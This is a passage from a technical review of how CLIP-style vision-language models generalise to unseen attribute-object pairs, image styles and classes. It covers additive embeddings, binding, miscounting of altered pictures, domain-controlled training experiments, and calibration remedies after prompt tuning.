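The list averages only 21 attributes per object, so a model that recognises the object has few attributes left to choose from. Removing the generator's failures may also have left the pairs that are easiest to depict. Even so, guessing among 21 attributes would be right less than 5% of the time, so the better models must have recognised many attributes on objects where they had never seen them. This is the clearest evidence that CLIP can compose an attribute with a single object. The evidence is weaker for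 models trained on private data, because nobody outside OpenAI could search its collection for the test pairs.

More data generally helped, but the choice of data mattered too. A model trained on a filtered version of the CommonPool collection did better than one trained on the unfiltered version, which had 7 billion more images. Among SigLIP models, those that were more accurate on ordinary ImageNet photographs were slightly less accurate on the odd pairs. A developer who chooses a model by its ImageNet score could therefore end up with a worse one for unusual objects.

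### How additive pretrained embeddings are

Abbasi and colleagues also tested whether CLIP's embeddings can be added and subtracted like the vectors in the theory. They added the text embedding of a new adjective to the embedding of a picture, then looked for the nearest picture in their collection. The result counted as correct if it showed the original object with the new attribute. The best model they tested succeeded 36% of the time and OpenAI's model 22%.

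In 2026, Uselis and colleagues measured the same property more systematically in CLIP, SigLIP and DINO, a family of models trained on images without captions. They used pictures in which every factor is known. Because an embedding also holds other information, they kept only the directions that classifiers for the dataset's concepts use. They then whitened the embeddings, rescaling them so that every direction has the same spread, and computed $R^2$, the share of the variation in the embeddings that a sum of one vector per concept value explains.

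The plain measure gave 0.95 in the earlier example even though the classifier labelled blue circles red. Whitening addresses this weakness and lowers the score for the same four points to 0.87. Whitened scores are therefore stricter, and they can't be compared directly with the scores above 0.8 that networks trained from scratch reached at high coverage.

The pretrained models scored 0.4 to 0.6. A network with random weights scored 0.12 to 0.42, depending on the dataset, and every pretrained model scored higher than it on every dataset. Some additive structure exists without training, perhaps because changing one factor often changes the pixels in a similar way whatever the other factors are. Pretrained models have more of this structure, but it still leaves around half of the variation unexplained.

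The theory also predicts that changes in different concepts are at right angles, with a cosine similarity of 0. The average similarity was 0.09 to 0.12 for pretrained models and 0.32 for the random network, so pretrained models come closer to meeting this condition than to exact addition.

To test whether the structure matters in practice, Uselis and colleagues trained linear classifiers on 10% of the combinations in each dataset and tested them on a different 10%. Models with a higher $R^2$ were more accurate on the new combinations in all three datasets, and the random network scored lowest on both measures. The pattern held when they changed the share of combinations used for training and when they replaced the trained classifiers with text prompts. The text-prompt test included Abbasi and colleagues' odd pairs.

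That agrees with the theory, but a correlation across models can't show that additive embeddings cause the higher accuracy, because a better encoder might have both. The combinations were new to the classifiers, but the encoders' pretraining data may have included similar images.

Captions may strengthen the separation of attribute and object in image embeddings, but they can't be its only source, because DINO trained without text and still reached a similar $R^2$. Abbasi and colleagues suggest that the separation starts in language. They argue that text embeddings divide easily into attribute and object because words are separate units, and that training CLIP to match images with text carries this division over to the images. In their measurements, text embeddings were more cleanly separated than image embeddings, and models with cleaner text embeddings had cleaner image embeddings.

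### Which attribute belongs to which object

So far the evidence on attributes concerns one object at a time. With several objects, a model also has to tie each attribute to the right one, which researchers call binding. Purely additive embeddings can't do this. Suppose the embedding of a scene were the sum of the vectors for everything in it. A picture of a yellow cube and a cyan cone would then have the embedding

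$$u_{\text{yellow}} + u_{\text{cube}} + u_{\text{cyan}} + u_{\text{cone}}$$

and so would a picture of a cyan cube and a yellow cone. To keep the two apart, the embedding needs a term that belongs to "yellow cube" as a pair. But this is the same kind of interaction term that made the blue circle unpredictable from the other three combinations. A model that has never seen a yellow cube can get the term right only if it follows some general rule for producing it, for example by multiplying the two vectors.

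*Does CLIP Bind Concepts?* (2022) found that CLIP did well on single pairs such as "red cube", but that it and several explicitly compositional models performed essentially at chance when they had to match attributes to the right objects. Fine-tuning didn't solve the problem in Pearson and colleagues' experiment, where CLIP performed close to chance when the wrong answers included swapped colours. CLIP may still encode which attributes belong to which objects. *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally* (2025) attributes the failure to how image and text embeddings are compared, rather than to either kind of embedding alone.

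Many groups have since tried to teach CLIP to bind, often by training it on pairs of captions with swapped attributes, and benchmark scores have risen. In *CLIP Models Generalize Less Than Compositional Benchmarks Suggest*, Peng, Uselis and colleagues (2026) asked whether these models had learned to bind or had only become familiar with more pairs. In a synthetic test, they sorted scenes by whether the model had seen all, some or none of their attribute-object pairs in training. For all nine versions of CLIP tested, accuracy was lower when the model had seen only some of the pairs, and lower still when it had seen none.

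Peng and colleagues then turned to ARO VG-A, the part of a popular benchmark that tests attributes. The model sees a photograph and two captions, such as "the green grass and the brown dog" and "the brown grass and the green dog". Green dogs are rare, so one can guess the correct caption without the photograph. They chose COCO, a widely used collection of captioned photographs, to stand in for the data on which developers usually train these methods. The attribute-object pairs in the correct captions also occurred in COCO 79.8% of the time, compared with 41.8% for the swapped captions.

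If those percentages refer to whole captions, it is easy to work out how far familiarity alone would get a model. It would choose the caption with pairs known from COCO and guess when both or neither had them. Its accuracy would be

$$50\% + \frac{79.8\% - 41.8\%}{2} = 69\%$$

without looking at a single photograph, when pure guessing gives 50%.

The remedy is to score only items where familiarity gives no hint, because either all the pairs in both captions occur in COCO or none do. Scoring this way changed the order of the methods on the leaderboard. The drop from seen to unseen pairs also appeared on the BiVLC and VisMin benchmarks, though with more noise. It is hard to test on completely new pairs with existing data, since only 1.2% of the items in ARO VG-A contain no pair from COCO.

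A separate comparison of many methods suggests that the problem is widespread. *Half-Truths Break Similarity-Based Retrieval* (2026) reports that the four best models across 16 benchmarks were all fine-tuned on COCO. They averaged 56% to 58%, compared with 52% for plain CLIP. Several of the benchmarks take their photographs from COCO or from Visual Genome, another standard collection. Training on larger collections didn't consistently help as much. The paper takes this as a sign that data quality matters more than quantity. Peng and colleagues' results suggest another explanation, that COCO helps partly because it resembles the tests. Both explanations could be true, and only tests without the shortcut can separate them.

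Models like CLIP can learn to bind attributes to objects, at least in simple synthetic scenes, although CLIP itself does this poorly. *How can embedding models bind concepts?* (2026) finds that CLIP's binding fails on unseen combinations, but it also reports results for similar models trained from scratch on synthetic scenes with up to two objects. The training data covered between 10% and 90% of the possible objects. At low coverage, the models recognised unseen objects hardly better than a model that only lists colours and shapes. With more coverage, accuracy rose sharply and came close to 100%. Recognising individual colours and shapes needed much less coverage. Binding thus seems to depend on coverage, as other kinds of composition do, but to need more of the possible combinations. Web captions probably contain fewer of them, because they rarely describe every object in a picture.

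### Familiar things with a part too many

Some chat models that answer questions about pictures combine a language model with CLIP's image encoder, and these can inherit CLIP's biases. Qu and Xie tested LLaVA, an open model built on CLIP, on two sets of questions about photographs. Its accuracy was 15 points lower when the words in the question and answer rarely appear together than when they often do. It was also more likely to answer "yes" when the words in a question often appear together.

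A picture of a familiar thing with an unusual feature is a harder test. Any large model has been trained on examples of "puma" and "five", but almost no photograph shows a puma with five legs. In *Vision Language Models are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) used an image generator to add a leg to 91 animals, and made similar changes to logos, flags, chessboards and other familiar things. They asked five leading models of the time neutral questions such as "How many legs does this animal have?"

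The models answered every question about the unaltered pictures correctly. On the altered pictures, their average accuracy was 17.05%, and about three-quarters of all their answers gave the usual number for the unaltered version. That average includes yes-or-no questions about optical illusions, which a guess gets right half the time. Without those questions, it would be about 11%. On the altered animals, average accuracy was 2.12%, and four of the five models scored below 1%.

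The errors seem to arise after the image is encoded. Vo and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the output of image encoders, and it answered the question about legs correctly 95.26% of the time. (They presumably used open models, since the encoders of the leading commercial ones are not public.) The extra leg is in the embedding, but the language model doesn't use it. The networks that Uselis and colleagues trained at medium coverage had a similar problem. Comparing the linear classifier with the chat models is a little unfair, because only the classifier was trained on altered pictures.

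Removing the background raised the models' average accuracy from 17% to 38%, apparently because they were slower to recognise the familiar thing. Some of the pictures are also hard for people, whose scores under a time limit ranged from about 45% to 96%.

Models from 2026 also often give the usual count when a picture shows a different one. In *CounterCount*, Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues (2026) made 554 pairs of normal and altered pictures and tested 16 models on them, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Sonnet 5. Average accuracy was 91.6% on the normal pictures and 49.5% on the altered ones. When the models were wrong about an altered picture, they gave the usual number 77% of the time. Sonnet 5 was the most accurate model on normal pictures, at 96.9%, but scored 47.5% on altered ones, below the open model Gemma-4-31B at 64.6%. People scored 97.5%, but this is based on the majority answer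 of 25 people for each picture, which hides individual mistakes.

Models gave the usual number for 64% to 67% of the pictures with a part missing, but for only 22% to 36% of those with a part added. Replacing "parrot" with "animal" in the question made almost no difference, so models seem to give the usual number because they recognise the parrot in the picture, not because they read its name. Warning the models that some images had been altered raised accuracy by 4.3 points.

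Alzahrani and colleagues switched off the models' step-by-step reasoning for the main test, so the 49.5% is for answers given without it. When they switched it on for four open models, scores rose by 3.8 points on average. They did not report the same comparison for the two commercial models. Vo and colleagues had found that accuracy rose to about 40% as reasoning got longer, then declined.

*SABRE* (Lan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports much lower scores for 2026 models. Six models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude 4.6, averaged between 17.8% and 31.3%. They scored 14% to 26% on the part that asks for counts, such as the number of legs on a five-legged chair. But Lan and colleagues built the test by discarding every question that Gemini 3.5 Flash answered correctly, so the low scores are partly a result of the selection and don't show how often a model would miscount an altered picture picked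 at random.

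## What happens when the image style or setting changes as well?

The audits of pretrained models mostly used images with unusual content, such as a checkered platypus or a puma with five legs. An ordinary object can also appear in a style or setting in which the model has never seen it. For example, the training data may include photographs of lions and sketches of other animals, but no sketches of lions. A hospital may have scans of a disease from only one type of scanner. Each case leaves some combination of class and domain unseen. The correct label for a sketch of a lion is still "lion", so the model has to recognise the animal despite the style, but doesn't have to name the style.

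### Where CLIP's robustness comes from

Models trained on ImageNet, which consists almost entirely of photographs, do badly on drawings. CLIP does much better. A small version from OpenAI correctly classifies 42.3% of the images in ImageNet-Sketch, a test set of sketches of ImageNet classes. This may be because CLIP learned what a lion looks like in any style, or because its training data contained many drawings.

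Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023), in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, checked whether CLIP's training data contained drawings very similar to those in the test. They measured how alike two images were by the cosine similarity of their CLIP embeddings. A version of CLIP trained on LAION correctly classified up to 69% of the test sketches that had duplicates in its training data, but only 35% of those with no close match.

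To test how much CLIP's accuracy on sketches depended on close matches in its training data, researchers removed those images and trained it again. For each test sketch, they found the most similar image in ImageNet's training set, then deleted every LAION image that resembled the sketch more closely than that. This removed 8.3 million of about 201 million images, and accuracy on the sketches fell from 50.2% to 44.8%. A model trained only on ImageNet, with the same accuracy on photographs, would be expected to reach about 14%, so close matches explain only a small part of CLIP's lead.

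But the remaining images still included many drawings. If the test contains a sketch of a dog, this method deletes very similar sketches of dogs and keeps sketches of cats. The paper therefore leaves open whether CLIP recognises the dog by combining what it learned from photographs of dogs and sketches of cats.

Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues removed the whole style instead in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024). They labelled 19,000 LAION images by hand as natural, rendition or ambiguous. Natural images keep fine texture, while renditions, such as sketches, paintings and clipart, have flat or simplified texture. They used these labels to train programs that sorted about 200 million images, strictly enough that about 98% of the images accepted into either group belonged there. This produced 57 million natural images and 16 million renditions. They also removed images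 of the wrong kind from the standard tests, several of which mixed the two.

They then trained CLIP from scratch on different sets of about 57 million images. The table gives average accuracy in percent on the cleaned tests.

| training images | natural images | renditions |
|---|---|---|
| natural images only | 39.7 | 17.8 |
| random sample of LAION | 37.0 | 39.6 |
| natural images, with 13 million replaced by renditions | 39.0 | 40.8 |
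| natural images, with 16 million replaced by renditions | 38.6 | 42.1 |

When the training data contained no renditions, accuracy on renditions fell by more than half, while accuracy on natural images rose slightly. The proportion lost was about the same whether the training set had 4 million images or 57 million. Mayilvahanan and colleagues conclude that web-scale training creates an "illusion" of generalisation to new domains.

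That wording is a little too strong for their results. A score of 17.8% on tests with hundreds of classes is far above chance, although the few misfiled images in the natural set may have contributed. They also found that a model trained on more natural images needs far fewer renditions to reach a given accuracy on renditions, so some of what it learns from photographs carries over.

A small share of renditions also seems to go a long way. The random sample contained an estimated 8% to 14%, or roughly 5 to 8 million, yet it did almost as well as the set with 13 million. Its many ambiguous images, such as collages and photographs with large drawn elements, may have helped too. (The paper doesn't settle which mixture is best. Its text recommends between one and three natural images per rendition, while a figure caption has the ratio the other way round.)

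The 2023 and 2024 results are compatible, although the 2024 paper presents its own as a direct challenge to the earlier one. CLIP needs drawings in its training data to do well on drawings, but most of them don't have to resemble the test images closely. This would be expected if CLIP composes, learning the style from some drawings and the class from photographs, but also if the pruned data still held plenty of less similar sketches of the same classes. Even after pruning for six tests at once, at least 6.4% of the images (about 12 million) were renditions. Neither study controlled which classes those drawings showed.

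It is also uncertain whether the result holds for newer and larger models. The 2024 experiments used one small type of image encoder and at most 57 million images, and the argument for extending the result to larger models relies on how stable the loss was across that range. In 2026, Uselis and colleagues tested newer encoders, such as SigLIP 2, DINOv3 and MetaCLIP 2, on new combinations. But they used the encoders as released, without controlling which styles were in the pretraining data, so their results can't show where robustness to style comes from.

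### Controlling which classes appear in which style

Kempf and colleagues trained their own CLIP models so that they could decide which classes appeared in which domain. They used DomainNet, a collection of 345 classes in six domains: photographs, clipart, infographics, paintings, sketches and "quickdraw", which consists of simple doodles. They set aside 15 varied classes, including lion, banana, pizza, saxophone and traffic light, and compared four training mixtures. With sketches as the test domain, the mixtures were:

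| mixture | photographs | clipart, infographics, paintings, doodles | sketches |
|---|---|---|---|
| photographs only | all classes | none | none |
| sketches left out | all classes | all classes | none |
| some sketches, few styles | all classes | none | 330 classes |
| some sketches, many styles | all classes | all classes | 330 classes |

The photographs came from DomainNet and a captioned version of ImageNet. Where the mixtures included other styles, Kempf and colleagues removed some images to keep the training sets about the same size, so that a better score could not simply come from more data. Every model was tested on the same task, classifying sketches of the 15 reserved classes by choosing among all 345 classes. Random guessing would be right about 0.3% of the time.

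They repeated the experiment with each of the other drawn styles as the test domain. The last row of the next table shows a fifth mixture that includes the reserved classes in the test style, to estimate the best achievable accuracy. The figures are percentages averaged over three training runs.

| | clipart | infographics | paintings | doodles | sketches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| photographs only | 20.3 | 11.8 | 34.1 | 0.8 | 19.5 |
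| test style left out | 27.4 | 13.6 | 33.8 | 4.8 | 30.1 |
| some of test style, few styles | 17.1 | 10.8 | 31.4 | 2.0 | 19.2 |
| some of test style, many styles | 27.6 | 12.7 | 34.6 | 1.7 | 28.1 |
| reserved classes included | 36.6 | 18.8 | 41.8 | 51.5 | 44.3 |

Varying the image style made the largest difference. Adding other styles to the photographs raised accuracy on sketches from 19.5% to 30.1%, even though the training data contained no sketches. It made no difference for paintings, probably because paintings keep much of the detail of photographs, which the model could already use.

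Training styles similar to the test style helped most. When Kempf and colleagues added styles one at a time, clipart and paintings raised accuracy on sketches substantially, while infographics and doodles added little or slightly lowered it. The benefit of a style also depended on which others were already present. Adding doodles improved accuracy on clipart, but much less once the training set included sketches. They suspect that the model learns similar features from doodles and sketches, since both are mostly black outlines on a white page.

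Even in the best case, these models were less accurate than one that had seen the reserved classes in the test style. For most styles, accuracy rose roughly in a straight line as images of those classes in the test style were added to the training data, in steps from 5% to 80% of the number in the test set. Adding a handful of sketches of lions, for example, would therefore help only a little.

A classifier trained on class labels instead of captions also improved with more varied styles, but it was less accurate than CLIP throughout. The richer information in captions may explain the difference.

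### Why sketches of other classes may not help

The model trained on sketches of 330 classes scored 28.1%, while the model trained without any sketches scored 30.1%. Kempf and colleagues take this as a sign that compositional generalisation can be weaker than domain generalisation, although it looks like the easier task, since training on sketches should help a model recognise a sketched lion.

The difference is small and varies with the set-up. They repeated the comparison with other image encoders, other collections of photographs and a different training loss, using clipart and sketches as test styles. When the model also trained on many other styles, including some of the test style was better than leaving it out in seven of the twelve comparisons they list and worse in five. When the only other training images were photographs, including it was worse in ten of twelve. The safer conclusion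 is that partial exposure brings no reliable benefit when the model trains on many other styles, and usually does some harm when it doesn't.

The proposed explanation is that the model learns a shortcut. In training, every sketch shows one of the 330 classes and none shows a lion, so the model can learn that a sketch is never a lion. A network trained without any red 6s makes the same error when it treats red as evidence against 6.

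Suppose that, based on shape alone, a sketch of a lion has a similarity of 0.30 to the caption for "lion" and 0.26 to the caption for "tiger". If the model was trained on sketches of tigers but not of lions, the sketched style might raise the "tiger" score by 0.03 and lower the "lion" score by 0.03. The model would then classify the sketch as a tiger, because "tiger" would score 0.29 and "lion" 0.27.

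Kempf and colleagues tested this by replacing the sketches of the 330 classes with sketches from ImageNet-Sketch, using only classes that were not among the 345 possible answers. The model still learned the style, but no longer from classes that compete with "lion" in the test. Accuracy rose from 28.1% to 36.9%, closing more than half of the gap to 44.3%. With few styles, it rose from 19.2% to 27.1%. They also mixed both kinds of sketches and reduced the number of competing classes step by step, and accuracy rose each time.

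This is good evidence for the shortcut, but it doesn't mean that the model has stopped using it. In the example, the replacement sketches would include neither lions nor tigers, so the sketched style would lower both scores equally and "lion" would still win. If the list of answers also included the classes in the replacement sketches, the problem would probably return. The gain may have another source as well, since the replacement sketches come from a different collection and can cover more classes. (About 550 ImageNet classes have no counterpart in DomainNet.)

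On this reading, the model trained on 330 classes can recognise more of the sketched lions than its score suggests, but misclassifies them because of the same bias towards seen classes that affects attribute-based classifiers. Subtracting a constant from the scores of the classes sketched in the training data, as Chao and colleagues did for seen classes, might correct some of these errors, although the correction would have to apply only to sketches. Choosing training sketches that avoid the test classes is rarely possible, because the developers of a general model like CLIP don't know which labels its users will want.

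The results differed when the photographs came from CC12M, a larger web collection that also contains many drawings. A model trained on CC12M without any of DomainNet's drawn styles reached 48.3% on sketches. Adding the other styles raised this only to 51.2%, and adding sketches of 330 classes as well gave 51.7%. CC12M's own sketches presumably show many other classes, including some lions, which would weaken the shortcut. Models trained on the open web are probably closer to this case than to the smaller experiment.

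### Why doodles fail

Doodles were the only style where the models almost completely failed on the reserved classes. With many styles in training, accuracy was 50.7% on doodles of classes the model had seen as doodles, but only 1.7% on doodles of the reserved classes. A model trained on doodles of the reserved classes reached 51.5% accuracy on those doodles, so poor drawings can't be the main reason for the failure.

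Kempf and colleagues first suspected the captions. About half of the captions for the drawn images named the style, as in "a doodle of a lion", and the rest used a neutral word such as "picture". Doodles look so different from the other images that the model might have learned to match them to the word "doodle" without placing them near other pictures of the same class. The doodle embeddings did form a separate cluster. With only neutral captions, that cluster largely merged with the others, but accuracy on the reserved classes fell to 0.7%.

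They then looked at how the models arrive at their embeddings. One method used a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites an embedding as a combination of a few features from a long learned list. For each reserved class, they compared the features most often active in one style with those most often active in another. In models trained on varied styles, the share of these features that sketches had in common with other styles was 3 to 4 percentage points higher than in models trained only on photographs. For clipart, it was about 7 points higher. The more successful models therefore seem to represent a sketched lion and a photographed lion with somewhat more similar features.

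For the doodles, they compared the layers before the embedding in the model trained with neutral captions. They identified the neurons that most influenced the prediction for a class in a given style, then the earlier neurons that most influenced those. This gave a "circuit", a map of the parts of the network responsible for the prediction. Circuits for doodles shared fewer neurons with those for other styles and were also less similar in structure, scoring 0.218 compared with 0.268 for the other styles.

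Kempf and colleagues' explanation is that the model processes doodles along a largely separate route. The model can learn to recognise a doodled tiger from doodles of tigers, but it can't use what it learned about lions from photographs to recognise a doodled lion. This fits the high accuracy on familiar doodles and the near-zero accuracy on new ones. But the difference between 0.218 and 0.268 is modest, and doodles are the only style on which the model failed this badly. Kempf and colleagues also did not test whether forcing the model to share circuits would raise its accuracy, so the separate circuits might be a by-product of the failure rather than its cause.

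### Separating class from domain during fine-tuning

Most developers start from a pretrained model and fine-tune it on their own images, which usually lack some combinations of class and domain. Wang, Si and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Compositional Generalization via Compositional Feature Alignment*, try to reduce the harm by giving class and domain separate directions in the embedding. The method has two stages:

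1. With the encoder frozen, train two linear classifiers on its embeddings, one for the class and one for the domain, and keep their weight vectors at right angles.
2. Freeze both classifiers and train the encoder, so that the embeddings move to fit them.

For an embedding *z*, a class classifier $W_1$ with *K* classes and a domain classifier $W_2$ with *E* domains, training minimises

$$\frac{1}{K} L_{\text{class}}(W_1 z) + \lambda \frac{1}{E} L_{\text{domain}}(W_2 z), \qquad W_1 W_2^{\top} = 0$$

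Each *L* is a cross-entropy loss, and λ sets the weight given to the domain. Wang and colleagues prove that, at the global optimum, the embedding of every training image is the sum of one vector for its class and one for its domain, and that these two vectors are orthogonal. Uselis and colleagues later proved that this structure, linear factorisation with orthogonal changes, is necessary for stable generalisation to new combinations.

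The proof assumes that training can set the embedding of each training image freely, so it covers only the combinations in the training set. Wang and colleagues say that images of other combinations may not follow the pattern, and Montero and colleagues had already found this problem in their own encoders. In the main experiments, λ was zero in the second stage because other values made no difference to accuracy. The domain classifier could then influence the encoder only indirectly, through its effect on the class classifier in the first stage. The theorem doesn't describe that procedure because it needs both terms.

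To test the method, they assembled a set of benchmarks called CG-Bench from four existing collections:

- Office-Home shows everyday objects in four styles.
- For DomainNet, they reserved the 20% of class-domain combinations on which plain CLIP was least accurate.
- iWildCam has pictures of 182 kinds of animals from automatic wildlife cameras. Wang and colleagues used CLIP to sort them into six settings (forest, trail or savanna, each in colour or greyscale), and tested combinations with at most 20 training images.
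- FMoW has satellite images of 62 kinds of buildings and land use in five world regions. The test images are more recent than the training images, and the score is the accuracy in the worst region.

The tests on wildlife cameras and satellite images don't isolate the effect of unseen combinations, because some of the animal combinations are merely rare and the satellite test also involves a change over time.

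The table gives CLIP's accuracy in percent, first on familiar combinations and then on missing or rare ones. "Averaged" means the researchers averaged the fine-tuned model's weights with the original's, a common way to limit the damage fine-tuning does to a pretrained model.

| | no fine-tuning | ordinary fine-tuning | feature alignment | ordinary fine-tuning, averaged | feature alignment, averaged |
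|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office-Home | 89.2 / 50.3 | 94.3 / 51.0 | 94.3 / 54.3 | 93.7 / 52.5 | 93.1 / 56.9 |
| DomainNet | 61.7 / 6.6 | 82.0 / 7.5 | 81.6 / 7.3 | 76.4 / 8.7 | 76.5 / 9.2 |
| iWildCam | 13.7 / 6.9 | 74.5 / 16.5 | 74.0 / 18.3 | 67.0 / 13.7 | 74.6 / 19.7 |
| FMoW | 20.4 / 18.8 | 65.8 / 38.7 | 65.3 / 41.6 | 49.5 / 40.6 | 53.5 / 36.6 |

Ordinary fine-tuning mostly teaches the model the combinations in the training set. On DomainNet, it raised accuracy by 20 points on familiar combinations and by less than 1 point on unfamiliar ones. Feature alignment beat ordinary fine-tuning on unfamiliar combinations by 3.3 points on Office-Home, 1.8 on the wildlife cameras and 2.9 on the satellite images, with almost no loss of accuracy on familiar ones. On DomainNet, feature alignment gave no gain without averaging, and on the satellite images, averaging more than cancelled the gain.

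Some of the benefit of feature alignment may come from balancing the data, since its first stage shows the classifiers rare classes and domains more often. When Wang and colleagues added only balancing by domain to ordinary fine-tuning, accuracy on the satellite images was 41.8%, slightly higher than with feature alignment. For the wildlife cameras, they also report macro F1, a score that counts every species equally and reflects both missed animals and false alarms. Feature alignment raised it from 22.2 to 31.0, while balancing the combinations of species and setting raised it to 30.0.

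With DINOv2 instead of CLIP, feature alignment beat ordinary fine-tuning by less than 1 point on three of the four benchmarks. On the fourth, wildlife cameras, it raised accuracy from 14.4% to 22.8%. But an older two-stage method, which also trains the classifier before the encoder and has no domain classifier, reached 23.1%.

Feature alignment doesn't need many domain labels. On Office-Home, accuracy on missing combinations was 53.4% when only a tenth of the images had domain labels, and 52.0% when CLIP predicted all the domain labels. The method does need some labelled images of missing combinations, because Wang and colleagues used them to choose the training settings.

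They attribute part of the remaining gap to errors in the datasets. Some of DomainNet's "clipart" images are photographs on a white background, and its class "bush", meant for the plant, includes pictures of President George Bush. The combinations reserved for testing were those on which CLIP was least accurate, so they probably include many such errors, along with the doodles that CLIP classifies so poorly. A model would therefore fail less often on a missing combination chosen at random than the scores below 10% on DomainNet suggest.

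## Does the model's confidence warn of failure on unseen classes?

A fine-tuned CLIP model that misclassifies most pictures of missing combinations would do less harm if its confidence on them were low, because a person could then check those cases. CLIP gives each answer a probability, but this only compares the classes on the list with one another, so it can be high even when all of them are wrong.

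Suppose the list is horse, cow and dog, and a picture has cosine similarities of 0.25, 0.22 and 0.20 to the three prompts. With CLIP's usual scale of 100, the scores are 25, 22 and 20, and the probability of "horse" is

$$\frac{e^{25}}{e^{25}+e^{22}+e^{20}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-3}+e^{-5}} \approx \frac{1}{1+0.050+0.007} \approx 0.95$$

The formula has no term for "none of these". If a picture of a zebra has the same three similarities, the model still labels it a horse with 95% confidence.

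For a given number of classes, the confidence depends only on the differences between the similarities. Similarities of 0.15, 0.12 and 0.10 would therefore also give 95%, although the picture would match every prompt much less well. Adding more classes can also lower the confidence. With 997 more classes at a similarity of 0.18 each, the confidence in "horse" for the original picture would fall to 51%.

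### Calibration before and after fine-tuning

Calibration is the agreement between a model's confidence and how often it is right. When a well-calibrated model labels pictures with 80% confidence, about 80% of those labels are correct. To measure the mismatch, researchers sort the test pictures into *K* bands by confidence and compute the expected calibration error:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{n_k}{N} \left| \text{accuracy}_k - \text{confidence}_k \right|$$

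Here $n_k$ of the *N* pictures fall in band *k*. Suppose one band has 60 pictures, with an average confidence of 90% and an accuracy of 75%, and another has 40, with an average confidence of 60% and an accuracy of 65%. The calibration error is 0.6 × 15 + 0.4 × 5 = 11%. A low calibration error does not make confidence useful for finding mistakes. A model that is right 30% of the time and has 30% confidence on every picture has a calibration error of zero, but its confidence is the same for right and wrong labels.

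Most measurements for CLIP concern prompt tuning, which keeps the encoders frozen and trains a few vectors, such as those that replace "a photo of a". In *Towards Calibrating Prompt Tuning of Vision-Language Models*, Sharifdeen, Shamshad and colleagues (2026) divided the classes in each of 11 datasets into two groups. They tuned CLIP on 16 pictures per class from one group, then tested it on both. The table gives the average calibration error in percent for three tuning methods. CoOp trains the prompt freely, MaPLe also adapts the image side, and KgCoOp keeps the trained prompt close to a handwritten one.

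| | classes used for tuning | new classes |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP, no tuning | 3.58 | 4.43 |
| CoOp | 6.35 | 12.45 |
| MaPLe | 3.19 | 5.76 |
| KgCoOp | 6.02 | 3.71 |

Untuned CLIP is fairly well calibrated on both the classes used for tuning and the new ones, although its pretraining data may have included pictures of either. Tuning with CoOp nearly triples the calibration error on new classes and lowers accuracy on them from 74.3% to 68.3%. On new types of aircraft, the tuned model was right 25% of the time and had a calibration error of 30%. If it was overconfident in every confidence band, its average confidence was about 55%.

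Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Vocabulary Calibration for Fine-tuned CLIP*, found a similar error for CoOp on new classes, 13.84%, but only 2.95% on the classes used for tuning. Much of the difference between the two papers on the tuned classes comes from the aircraft dataset, without which Sharifdeen and colleagues' average would be 4.41%. Ahamed, Ansaff and colleagues (2026), in *M-PFT*, list 6.82% for tuned classes and 12.63% for new ones, but these equal Sharifdeen and colleagues' averages with ImageNet left out, so they are probably not independent measurements.

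All three papers report that tuning tends to make a model underconfident on the classes it trained on and overconfident on new ones. Answers given with just under 90% confidence on a dataset of textures were wrong roughly half the time, a gap of 41.6 percentage points between confidence and accuracy. Wang and colleagues trace the overconfidence to the text embeddings. Tuning moves the embeddings of new classes away from those of the tuned classes, and the model is more confident about classes whose embeddings lie further away.

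### Correcting the confidence

The standard correction, temperature scaling, multiplies all of a model's scores by one constant, which developers fit on labelled pictures. This changes the model's confidence without changing its answers, but a single constant cannot raise confidence on one group of classes while lowering it on another. When Wang and colleagues fitted the constant on the tuned classes, CoOp's calibration error on new classes fell only from 13.84% to 12.95%. Fitting it on the new classes lowered the error there to 7.56% but raised the error on the tuned classes from 2.95% to 13.05%.

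Their remedy, distance-aware calibration, uses a different constant for each new class. Let $\bar d(c)$ be the average distance from the text embedding of class *c* to its five nearest tuned classes. When the model predicts *c*, the method multiplies the scale by

$$\gamma(c) = \frac{\exp(-\bar d_{\text{after tuning}}(c))}{\exp(-\bar d_{\text{before tuning}}(c))}$$

If tuning increased the distance for "horse" from 0.6 to 0.9, γ would be about 0.74. The scale would drop from 100 to 74, and the confidence in the horse example from 95% to 88%. The method needs only the class names. It halved CoOp's calibration error on new classes to 7.00%, which is still higher than untuned CLIP's. It made little difference to methods that were already well calibrated, such as KgCoOp, whose error went from 4.36% to 4.32%.

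Other methods act during tuning. Sharifdeen and colleagues add one penalty that keeps the gap between the right class and its closest rival large and steady, and another that keeps the overall arrangement of the text embeddings close to the original. With both penalties, CoOp's error on new classes fell from 12.45% to 4.79%. *Understanding and Mitigating Miscalibration in Prompt Tuning for Vision-Language Models* (2024) describes a penalty that uses words outside the tuned classes.

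Ahamed and colleagues push the text embeddings of different classes apart while keeping each one near its original position. Averaged over nine tuning methods, the error on new classes was 5.98% without a remedy, 4.70% with distance-aware calibration, 4.21% with Sharifdeen and colleagues' method and 3.86% with their own. In a test with MaPLe, keeping the embeddings near their original positions accounted for almost all of the improvement on new classes, lowering the error from 6.18% to 4.28%, while pushing them apart on its own raised it to 6.80%. The method therefore works largely by limiting how far tuning can move the model from the original CLIP.

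A model can also adjust its prompt to each unlabelled test picture, without any training pictures. *Rethinking the Test-Time Prompt Tuning Objective from the Perspective of Calibration* (2026) reports an average error of 3.65% for its version of this approach, compared with 4.46% and 5.32% for two earlier versions.

There is less evidence on changes of domain. Ahamed and colleagues tested MaPLe on five variants of ImageNet. On new classes, the average error was 4.03% for untuned CLIP, 2.90% after tuning, 2.55% with Sharifdeen and colleagues' remedy and 1.95% with their own. Tuning therefore lowered the average error in this test, and both remedies lowered it further. But the test covers only one tuning method, and the average can be low even if the error on one variant is high. The 0.6-point difference between the remedies is also small, given that results on new classes varied by about 0.4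 points between training runs in another experiment by Ahamed and colleagues.

### Whether to flag a picture or name it

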